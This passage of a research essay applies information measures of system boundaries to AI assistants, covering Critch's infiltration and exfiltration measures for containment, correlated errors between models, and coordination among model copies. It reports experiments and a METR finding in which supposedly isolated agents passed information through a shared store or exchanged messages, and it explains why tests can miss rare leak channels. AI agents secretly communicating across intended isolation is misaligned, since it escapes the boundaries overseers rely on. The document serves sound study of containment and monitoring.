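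This limit has little effect on the boundaries in the earlier examples, which depended on a few bits at most. It matters more for ranking rich systems, such as a cell and the body that contains it, by their total self-prediction.

Guaranteeing both an upper and a lower bound on shared information takes many observations, even when the amount shared is small. By a formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), an observer needs about 265,000 observations to estimate the information shared by two bits to within 0.1 bits, with 95% confidence and whatever the bits' probabilities, and about 50 million to estimate it to within 0.01 bits. The formula is conservative, and in favourable cases an observer needs far fewer observations to establish that two bits share very little information.

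### Why a closed boundary is harder to establish

An observer can detect a flow by finding one pattern that chance is unlikely to explain, but has to rule out every pattern to show that a boundary is closed. Suppose the environment consists of 20 random bits, and the system's next state is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise. The environment fully determines the next state, so nC is 1 bit, but knowing any 19 of the bits doesn't help predict that state. An observer who tested the bits singly, in pairs or even in groups of 19 would find no flow and might conclude that the system is closed.

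Repeated environment states reveal the flow. The environment has about a million possible states, but in a record of 5,000 steps, about 12 pairs of steps will have the same environment state. In every such pair, the system's next state is the same after both steps, which would happen by chance in about one in 4,000 records.

Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, use repeats in a general test of whether a quantity with the form of nC is zero or at least some threshold ε. When the same system state occurs twice, their method can combine the next state from one occurrence with the environment from the other. If the environment adds nothing, these mixed records should look like the real ones. When all three variables have d states, the observations needed grow no faster than about

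d^(7/4) / ε

leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning all the probabilities would take about d³. For ten bits per variable, d^(7/4) is about 185,000 and d³ is about a billion. This builds on *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017), which gave the first test to need fewer observations than there are combinations. There is still a minimum. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) points out that with too few observations, no valid test can reliably distinguish independence from dependence.

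For variables with few states, an observer can show that any flow is smaller than ε, but not that it is exactly zero, because a small enough leak would produce almost the same data. Seyfried and colleagues accept either answer when the true value lies between zero and ε. The observer must choose ε, just as someone had to decide how much a Markov blanket could leak. For the blanket in an earlier example, which leaked 0.0025 bits, a standard test would need about 2,300 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting the leak, even if the observer already knew that everything was Gaussian.

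The problem is much worse if the system's state is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests that wrongly report dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the variables are conditionally independent. It proves that such a test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any conditional dependence that does exist. The test therefore does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

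*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that explains why. In the terms used here, suppose the thirtieth decimal place of the system's present state influences both its next state and the environment. The present state then contains everything the environment reveals about the next state, so nC is zero. But to an observer who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place, the environment seems to predict the next state and the system's present state seems irrelevant. So for any apparent flow into a system with a continuous state, there is a closed system that would produce nearly the same record.

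Shah and Peters note that the problem disappears if the variable to hold fixed has only a few values, since an observer can then run an ordinary test for each value. Dividing a continuous state into a few bands to allow such tests discards the later decimal places, so a closed system could then have a positive nC.

When the state is continuous, detecting a flow also requires assumptions, though weaker ones than certifying its absence. Shah and Peters proposed a test that uses the system's present state to predict the environment and, separately, the system's next state, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions improve fast enough as data accumulate. For instance, if both have a mean squared error of 0.01 with 10,000 observations, their shared mistakes could produce a false covariance of up to 0.01, which is as large as the usual sampling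 noise. A study by He and colleagues found that such mistakes are the main reason a popular family of tests produces too many false positives. If the predictions are good, correlated errors are evidence of a flow, but uncorrelated errors rule out only flows that would produce a correlation.

An experimenter can avoid the impossibility result by setting the environment with a coin toss. The experimenter then knows how likely each setting was for every state of the system, and both papers note that a valid and useful test exists when such probabilities are known. This is another reason to prefer interventions, besides what they reveal about causes.

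### Searching many partitions

A search over partitions makes estimation errors worse by selecting for them. Suppose an observer has 1,000 steps of data on a million candidate systems, each a single random bit with a true A* of zero. Estimating A* from counted frequencies gives an average of about 0.0007 bits, which is harmless, but the highest of the million estimates will be about 0.018 bits, 25 times the average. Twenty variables can be partitioned in about a million ways. These partitions overlap, so their errors are not independent and the inflation is usually smaller, but larger systems also have larger errors. A search for high A* and low nC favours partitions for which chance has raised the estimate of A* and lowered the estimate of nC.

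Kirkley's study of air pollution used hourly readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong in April 2025, which allow 306 possible directed links. If nothing were connected, a test at the 5% level would still report about 15 of them. The standard test reported 93 links, and 32 remained after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This lowers the permitted rate to about one in 6,000 for each link, but Kirkley compared each link with only 1,000 shuffled records, too few to measure a rate that small. His own measure kept 20 links. April had several dust storms, which would have affected many stations in turn, and neither the Bonferroni correction nor Kirkley's measure removes a false flow from a common cause.

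Rajpal and colleagues avoided this kind of selection in their ecosystem study by reporting the average for each group size instead of the value for the best group.

### What an observer can repair

To estimate the bias, the observer shuffles the order of the environment's record, which destroys any real connection, and recalculates the flow. Any flow that remains is an error due to limited data, so the observer subtracts it from the original estimate. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) recommends this method for a generalised form of transfer entropy and advises shuffling whichever series contributes most to the bias.

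But shuffling also breaks the connection between the environment and the system's present state, which nC is supposed to take into account. Suppose the environment is an exact copy of a five-bit system whose next state is random. Counting gives an nC of exactly zero, because the environment never differs from the system. After shuffling, counting over 100,000 steps gives about 0.24 bits. Subtracting this baseline produces a flow of −0.24 bits. In a similar case with a weak real flow, the subtraction could hide that flow. The observer could instead shuffle the environment only among moments when the system was in the same state, but this requires each state to occur many times.

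An observer can remove the bias of selection by searching one part of the record for the best partition and scoring that partition on another part. In the example of a million random bits, the winner's score would fall from 0.018 bits to about 0.0007 on a fresh record of 1,000 steps. The remaining 0.0007 bits come from the bias of counting, which held-out data don't remove. The two parts must also be far enough apart in time that the second isn't largely a continuation of the first, but an organism that grows or ages may have changed in between.

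Fresh data can also help measure the flow. As in Granger causality, the observer compares a model without the environment to one with it, but measures their errors on new data. McAllester and Stratos recommend a similar difference for mutual information, and show that it avoids the limit on guaranteed lower bounds. But it has no guarantee of its own, because each model overstates the uncertainty by some unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low. If the model with the environment uses it poorly, the system will look more closed than it is.

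Assuming a form for the relationship reduces the amount of data needed the most. In the tests by Czyż and colleagues, a method that assumes all the data are Gaussian needed very few observations and often did well even when the assumption was slightly wrong. But it failed on some distributions with many extreme values, and it would also fail on the XOR case, where S′ = S XOR E. No two of the three variables are correlated in that case, so the Gaussian formula gives an nC of zero however long the record is, although the true value is 1 bit.

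## Drawing boundaries around AI systems and their users

Some AI safety researchers want a precise definition of a boundary so that they can require AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and societies. They also want to use the definition to ensure that an AI system can affect the world only through channels its developers can watch.

### Critch's directed blankets

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) divides the state of the world at each time step into four parts. The last column of the table shows one way to apply them to a chat assistant.

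| Part | Symbol | In a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | V | The model's running computation and private notes |
| Active boundary | A | Replies and commands to tools |
| Passive boundary | P | Incoming messages and results from tools |
| Environment | E | Users, websites and other programs |

He then measures how much information leaks past the boundary in each direction:

infiltration = I(V′,A′;E|V,A,P)

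exfiltration = I(P′,E′;V|A,P,E)

Infiltration is how much information the environment adds to a prediction of the next interior and action when the observer already knows the present interior and boundary. Exfiltration is how much information the interior adds to a prediction of the next perception and environment. Each is calculated at every time step, then averaged or maximized over time to give a single figure. If both are zero, the inside and the outside exchange information only through the boundary.

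Infiltration resembles nC, but it leaves P′ out of what has to be predicted, because the environment is supposed to change what a system perceives. Suppose four independent random bits move round a ring from E to P to V to A and back to E. For the system made of V, A and P, nC is 1 bit. Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, although within three steps every bit inside has come from the environment. A perfect boundary in this sense lets outside influence in, but only through P. If V copied E directly instead of copying P, infiltration would be 1 bit.

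Critch hopes the definition will help with eight problems in AI safety, including containment (confining an AI system to restricted output channels), corrigibility (building a system that cooperates when people correct it) and limiting side effects. His examples of boundaries, quoted in Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a digital firewall and a national border. He also suggests that very different agents might agree to respect boundaries, because mutual information and causation mean the same to all of them. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find.

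The formulas may well mean the same to everyone, but two observers can still choose different inputs. The length of the time step can move a boundary, as the example of the bits that swap places showed, though Critch leaves it for later and doubts that it is crucial. The result also depends on how the observer combines the steps. If an assistant leaks 1 bit at one step in a thousand, its average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step and its maximum is 1 bit.

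### Can a blanket follow an agent?

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, objected to proposals of this kind with an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Someone who uses a Markov blanket usually starts with a graph in which each node stands for a particular place at a particular time. If an agent stays still or moves predictably, one can draw a blanket around the nodes it will occupy. But if it turns left or right depending on what it hears, no fixed set of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else. One could instead give the agent its own node at every moment, wherever it is, but drawing that graph requires having already identified the agent.

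A commenter persuaded Demski to withdraw the argument in that form. The variables in a blanket can be places, but they can also be quantities such as the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski added a note saying he had made the "unnecessary assumption" that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Critch's definition already allows for moving variables, because his four parts can be any functions of the world's state that together preserve all the information in that state.

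But that freedom also permits the mixing of variables that changed nC from 0 to 0.173 bits in the example of the two metal blocks, so someone who wanted to report a small leak could look for variables that gave one. Demski also pointed out that variables unrelated to a causal graph make it hard to say what counts as an input or an output, and Critch's account needs that distinction. The person who had replied to him agreed that the simplest version still lacks something about where the agent is.

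Later discussion on LessWrong, the forum where these posts appeared, raised the problem that infiltration depends on which histories an observer treats as possible. If a pattern in a simulated world drifts through empty space and never hits anything, many arbitrary boundaries will have almost no leakage. The case for a boundary is stronger if the pattern keeps its form when something hits it. The proposed remedy is to start with the stable mechanisms that produce such collisions, then test the boundary by intervening on those mechanisms, as in the method of Kenton and colleagues.

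In software, too, infiltration depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose a fault makes an assistant read one bit from another customer's file whenever a message contains a rare phrase. If one message in a thousand contains the phrase, infiltration is 0.001 bits. If the testers put it in half their messages, infiltration is 0.5 bits, and if they never think of it, infiltration is zero. The testers can learn what the phrase does by intervening, but only if someone thinks of trying it.

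### Which part of an assistant is the system?

An assistant might run on a language model, keep notes about its user between conversations, search the web and send emails. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), which discusses how people recognise an AI character, lists six ways of framing an AI self: the weights (the numbers fixed by training), a single instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the "scaffolded" system, which would include the assistant's notes and tools. It also describes work by Beckmann and Butlin, who consider a "virtual instance" that ends when the provider switches models, even if the user sees one unbroken conversation. They compare this with grouping all the segments in which the same model displays the same persona, and they regard the evidence as preliminary.

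We can't use the information measures to choose between these units, and for some units the scores are almost meaningless. Like an organism's lifelong type in the earlier example, the weights of a deployed model have an A* of zero in the model's own record, but an enormous A* if we treat the model as one of many that training could have produced. If a conversation's state is the whole transcript, each new state contains the previous one, so A* equals the entropy of the transcript and can only rise as the conversation goes on. A file that only stored the user's messages would also have a high A* for this reason.

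It seems better to choose the unit to fit the question. Someone asking whether one user's secrets can reach another user should study the notes and whatever can read or write them. Someone asking whether an update changed the assistant's advice should compare successive models. Physical location helps little with either question, because successive replies may come from different computers. The provider's account numbers and conversation labels let an observer follow the software from one machine to the next, but they reflect engineers' decisions rather than boundaries found in the data.

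### Tokens, turns and prompts

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is roughly a word or part of a word. While it writes a reply without using tools, each new token depends only on the text so far and a random draw, so nC is zero and the assistant is closed at each of these steps. Suppose the user's next message adds 100 bits and the assistant's reply takes 400 tokens. An observer who counts the message and each token as one step apiece finds an average nC of about 0.25 bits over the 401 steps. An observer who treats each turn of the conversation as one step finds 100 bits. Over a month, the conversation will probably have ended, the notes will have changed and the provider may have replaced the model, so the environment may have rebuilt most of the assistant.

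In one respect the probabilities are easier to obtain than for any organism, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. Its developer can multiply these to get the exact probability of a given reply. But the information that a reply carries about the prompt is

I(reply;prompt) = H(reply) − H(reply|prompt)

and both terms also depend on how often people send each prompt, which the model doesn't supply.

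With deterministic decoding, in which the assistant always picks the most probable token, the last term is zero. All the variability in the replies comes from the inputs, so the result is the entropy of the replies. For an assistant that answers only "yes" or "no", the entropy is 1 bit if half of the prompts lead to "yes" and zero if everyone sends the same prompt. The same software will therefore get different scores with ordinary customers, testers and attackers, and the mix of customers may change from week to week.

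### Copies that agree without communicating

Suppose two copies of this assistant use deterministic decoding and receive the same questions. They always give the same answers, although neither has sent the other anything. The questions are a common cause that an observer can record and account for. The observer can also account for the common cause if the copies choose tokens at random, as long as their random draws are independent and the observer records their full prompts.

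Training is a common cause that is much harder to record. If training gave every copy the same habit, that habit adds nothing to their mutual information because it never varies among them, even though they depend on it to agree. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied such habits in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up some points to remove a wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they are certain to end with 5 points.

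Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well with a copy of itself. In a game where GPT-5.2 played Bob, it took the light to mean "dog". In its written reasoning, each model presented its own convention as the usual or natural one. Shared training did not always produce agreement. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and began turning the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information about the animal. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models, adds that people and AI systems may fail to coordinate if different options stand out to them.

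Different models also make the same mistakes. In one set of test results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. In another set, two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors.

Training is only one possible reason for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong answers attract nearly every model. If a question has three wrong options and models that err choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose evenly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for each model's preferences among the options and still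 finds signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors. But it compared only 46 questions, and it says flawed questions could explain part of the result.

What the boundary is for determines whether such agreement is a reason to draw one boundary around all the copies. Critch notes that functional decision theory draws a single boundary. In that theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places. An experimenter who alters one copy's notes and finds that the others carry on as before has good reason to draw separate boundaries.

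### What engineers can do and biologists can't

Experiments of this kind are far easier with software than with ant colonies. An engineer can record the complete state of a running model, restore it, make a thousand copies and change one line of the notes in half of them. The engineer can also fix the random draws so that two runs differ only in that line. This removes the problem that a real organism has a single history, and it gives known odds for every intervention.

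The engineer can't restore everything, though. An email stays sent, a website may have changed since the first run, and the user remembers the earlier conversation. Retraining a large model many times would cost too much, so the effects of shared training are still hard to test directly. Researchers outside the company often can't inspect the model's internal state.

A simple intervention on memory can settle much about where to draw a boundary. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results. Two of the agents needed each other's results. For example, one had to multiply the sum of the digits of 861298 by a second sum, but only its partner had the number for the second sum. The instructions did not mention other agents, and the store appeared to be each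 agent's own.

With the shared store, both partners running GPT-6 Astra submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher repeated the test with independently written software. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, both partners were right in 0 of 50 runs in both versions. This is strong evidence that the agents passed the information through the shared store. The behaviour also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. With that instruction, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 without it.

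In Critch's terms, an observer could place the store in either the agent's interior or its passive boundary. If the observer treats it as the agent's memory, a partner's entry changes the interior from outside, which is infiltration. If the observer treats it as part of the passive boundary, the same entry is an ordinary perception and infiltration is zero. An engineer who thought the store was private would have placed it in the interior and would have wanted to know about the leak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's tests had exchanged messages.

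Even with a complete log, counting the wrong events can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. One read the other's result, 77, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues correctly recorded this as information crossing between agents, but the crossing was accidental and did not affect the answer. They therefore relied on the private store, rather than counts of reads, to show that sharing mattered.

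### Measuring groups of language models

Other researchers have asked whether a group of agents forms a unit of its own. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The game doesn't go well when all the agents respond in the same way. If the target is 100 and the total is 90, the total jumps to 110 when all ten agents add 2, then falls back to 90 when they all subtract 2.

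Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality and a life story, and some received these plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his measures compares how well the group predicts itself with how well its members predict it. If G is the gap between the group's total and the target, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, then

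score = I(G′;G) − [I(G′;X₁) + … + I(G′;X₁₀)]

A positive score means that the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. If all ten agents always copied one lasting random bit, and G were that bit, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits. If G instead recorded whether an odd number of agents had chosen 1, and this stayed the same while the individual choices were otherwise random, no single choice would give any information about G's next value, and the score would be 1 bit. Information found only in the combination of choices, as in XOR, therefore raises the score, while repetition lowers it.

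Because the games were short, Riedl sorted the guesses into two bands, looked mainly at pairs and triples of agents, and used estimators that reduce the bias of counting. As controls, he shuffled the guesses among agents so that they were no longer tied to particular agents, and shifted the agents' records in time so that they no longer lined up. He also removed time trends and compared the results with a baseline model that had no synergy between agents.

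Only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a score that passed the usual 5% test. Chance alone should produce about 5% if the test is exactly calibrated, so the evidence comes from the pooled groups, which gave a highly significant result. The corrected scores were also above zero on the whole in each condition, but the result was much weaker for agents told to think about the others (p = 0.02) than for agents given only the rules. Another measure instead favored the agents told to think about the others. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in that condition, and even there they gave hardly more information than the guesses of the best two.

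The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. A test of whether the instruction improved performance by increasing synergy narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Riedl warns that he used a single task and that synergy is hard to establish. His results are reasonable evidence that instructions change how agents' guesses fit together, but weaker evidence that the groups became units in a way that affects what they can do.

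They also don't locate a boundary, since Riedl decided in advance which ten agents made up each group. The feedback belongs partly inside the group and partly outside it. All ten agents receive it as a common input, but their guesses help produce it, so one agent can influence the others through it. An experimenter could separate the effect of the common input from the effect of this influence by giving some groups feedback recorded from a different group. Those agents would still have a common input but couldn't affect it.

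Shuffled controls need care when agents are learning. If two agents improve steadily at separate tasks, their scores rise together. Shuffling one record destroys this common trend, so the unshuffled data look coordinated by comparison. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the general problem in its title, and this problem is why Riedl's removal of time trends matters. Falling entropy is also ambiguous. According to *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026), it may mean that agents have reached a sound consensus or that they have dropped important information.

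In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) want to apply the same approach to the parts of one network, to groups of agents and to people working with AI. They describe research on several language models in which the middle layers showed the most synergy and the early and late layers the most redundancy. Disabling the more synergistic parts disproportionately hurt performance on complex tasks. A search for units could therefore extend beyond a single model, and could also find units inside it.

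They also argue that cloned components can provide only redundant information, and *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly derives a limit on what extra agents can add, based on how diverse the agents are. Yet in Riedl's simplest condition, groups of agents showed synergy even though the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions. The copies picked their words partly at random and built up different histories, so they behaved differently despite having the same weights. Riedl and Rosas also let the researcher choose how to divide information into parts, a choice that is disputed.

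### Boundaries around users

To apply Critch's formulas to a person, an observer would need to know the person's interior, V, but an AI company's records contain only what the person typed. Leaving V out can make a leak appear where there is none. Suppose a user told an assistant last month that she planned to visit Rome. She remembers the plan, and the assistant's notes record it. Today she books a flight to Rome without consulting the assistant. The notes help an observer who sees only today's messages predict the booking, but they add nothing for an observer who also knows what she remembers.

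Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure information flow from words alone. They use a language model to predict what one person will say next, with and without access to what the other has said. The improvement in prediction with access is a form of transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, an average of 1.70 bits per token passed from the persuader to the other person, and only 0.05 bits passed back. In 133 counselling sessions, the flow from therapist to client was about twice as high in the low-quality sessions as in the high-quality ones (1.62 against 0.76).

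A high flow is not in itself a warning sign. In the counselling sessions it may well reflect a therapist who lectures instead of listening, but a good teacher should also change what a student says next. The persuaders' personal stories were associated with a lower flow, but Goodall and colleagues say this does not mean the stories failed to persuade. They also caution that the values depend on the language model used for prediction, and a shared topic could drive what both people say.

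A more basic reason why information flow can't identify harm is that helpful and harmful advice can carry the same amount of information. Suppose a traveller asks which of two equally likely platforms a train leaves from. An honest assistant always names the right one, and a dishonest assistant always names the wrong one. If the traveller follows the advice, 1 bit passes from assistant to traveller in both cases. The advice also carries the same amount of information about the train, because anyone who knew that the dishonest assistant always lied could work out the right platform from its answer.

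Critch tries to separate harmful boundary crossings from harmless ones by asking whether a system's own decision-making continues to work. His example is two single-celled organisms that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens up as part of its own decision rule. For people, this is close to consent, and Critch mentions the ethical rules for research on human subjects. But this test makes the judgement depend on how the user decides, which nobody has recorded.

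### Passive logs and randomised exposure

Users' requests shape the replies that later affect them, so a simple comparison of replies and behaviour can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the people who ask an assistant about changing jobs already intend to leave. Whatever the assistant says, 90% of this group leave, and 10% of the others do. The assistant responds to how people phrase the question, and encourages 80% of those who intend to leave and 20% of those who don't.

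| How people came to receive encouragement | Left after encouragement | Left without it | Information between advice and leaving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant responded to their wording | 74% | 26% | 0.17 |
| The experimenter tossed a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the passive log, encouragement appears to nearly triple the chance of leaving, although it has no effect. Randomised exposure removes the connection between the user's intention and the reply, so it gives the right answer.

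A log of an AI system can be more useful than this comparison suggests, if it includes everything the assistant had when it wrote the reply. The user's intention can affect the reply only through that material. Any other variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and the developer can find the odds of each reply by running the assistant again on the same material. The developer can then compare people who received different replies and correct for how likely each reply was. With deterministic decoding, the same material always produces the same reply, so the log contains nothing to compare. The correction also becomes unreliable when some replies are extremely unlikely.

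Even a well-run trial can miss effects. Advice might make half of its readers more likely to act and the other half less likely by the same amount. The average effect would then be zero, even if the advice had changed every decision. This is the XOR problem again, with the type of person as the missing variable. A trial also measures only the outcomes and the period it covers. Some trials would be unethical, such as one that gave people bad medical advice to see whether they followed it.

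A small flow of information can matter a great deal when an assistant has many users. If advice raises the share of people who take an action from 50% to 55%, and half of them receive it, the advice and the action share only about 0.002 bits of information. A trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet among a million users, the advice would change the decisions of about 25,000 people, so a leakage threshold that seems strict for one user could be far too loose for all the users combined.

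### Declaring the frame

A developer who wants to make a claim about a boundary could first state the unit, the variables, the time step, the source of the prompts and the interventions allowed. The developer would also state the estimator and the largest leak they would tolerate, preferably before seeing any results. They would then repeat the measurement with other reasonable choices to see how much the result changes.

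The shared-memory experiments show why such checks matter. The second researcher first repeated the study with new wording for the tasks and instructions, and both partners running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 runs, compared with all 50 under the original wording. With GPT-5.4, the second researcher had to discard 49 of 50 runs because the agents' replies were invalid, although the original researchers had kept all 50 of theirs. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that the strictness of the software that read the replies could change a model's measured behaviour. A researcher who tested only the new wording could have greatly underestimated how often these agents would use a shared store.

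Within a declared frame, a developer could establish that a particular channel exists, such as the private store, or that changing one user's notes had no detectable effect on another user's replies in the tests. The developer could also estimate an upper limit on how often a specified leak occurs. If 3,000 independent tests produce no leak, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000 for prompts from the same source. A service with a million such conversations a day could still have up to about 1,000 leaks a day.

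The limit does not cover a new kind of prompt, a tool added later or a channel nobody thought to record. No number of tests can certify that the flow is exactly zero. The gap is wider for users, because a developer could show that an assistant changes what people decide and by how much, but would need evidence about their interests and consent to say whether it had harmed them.
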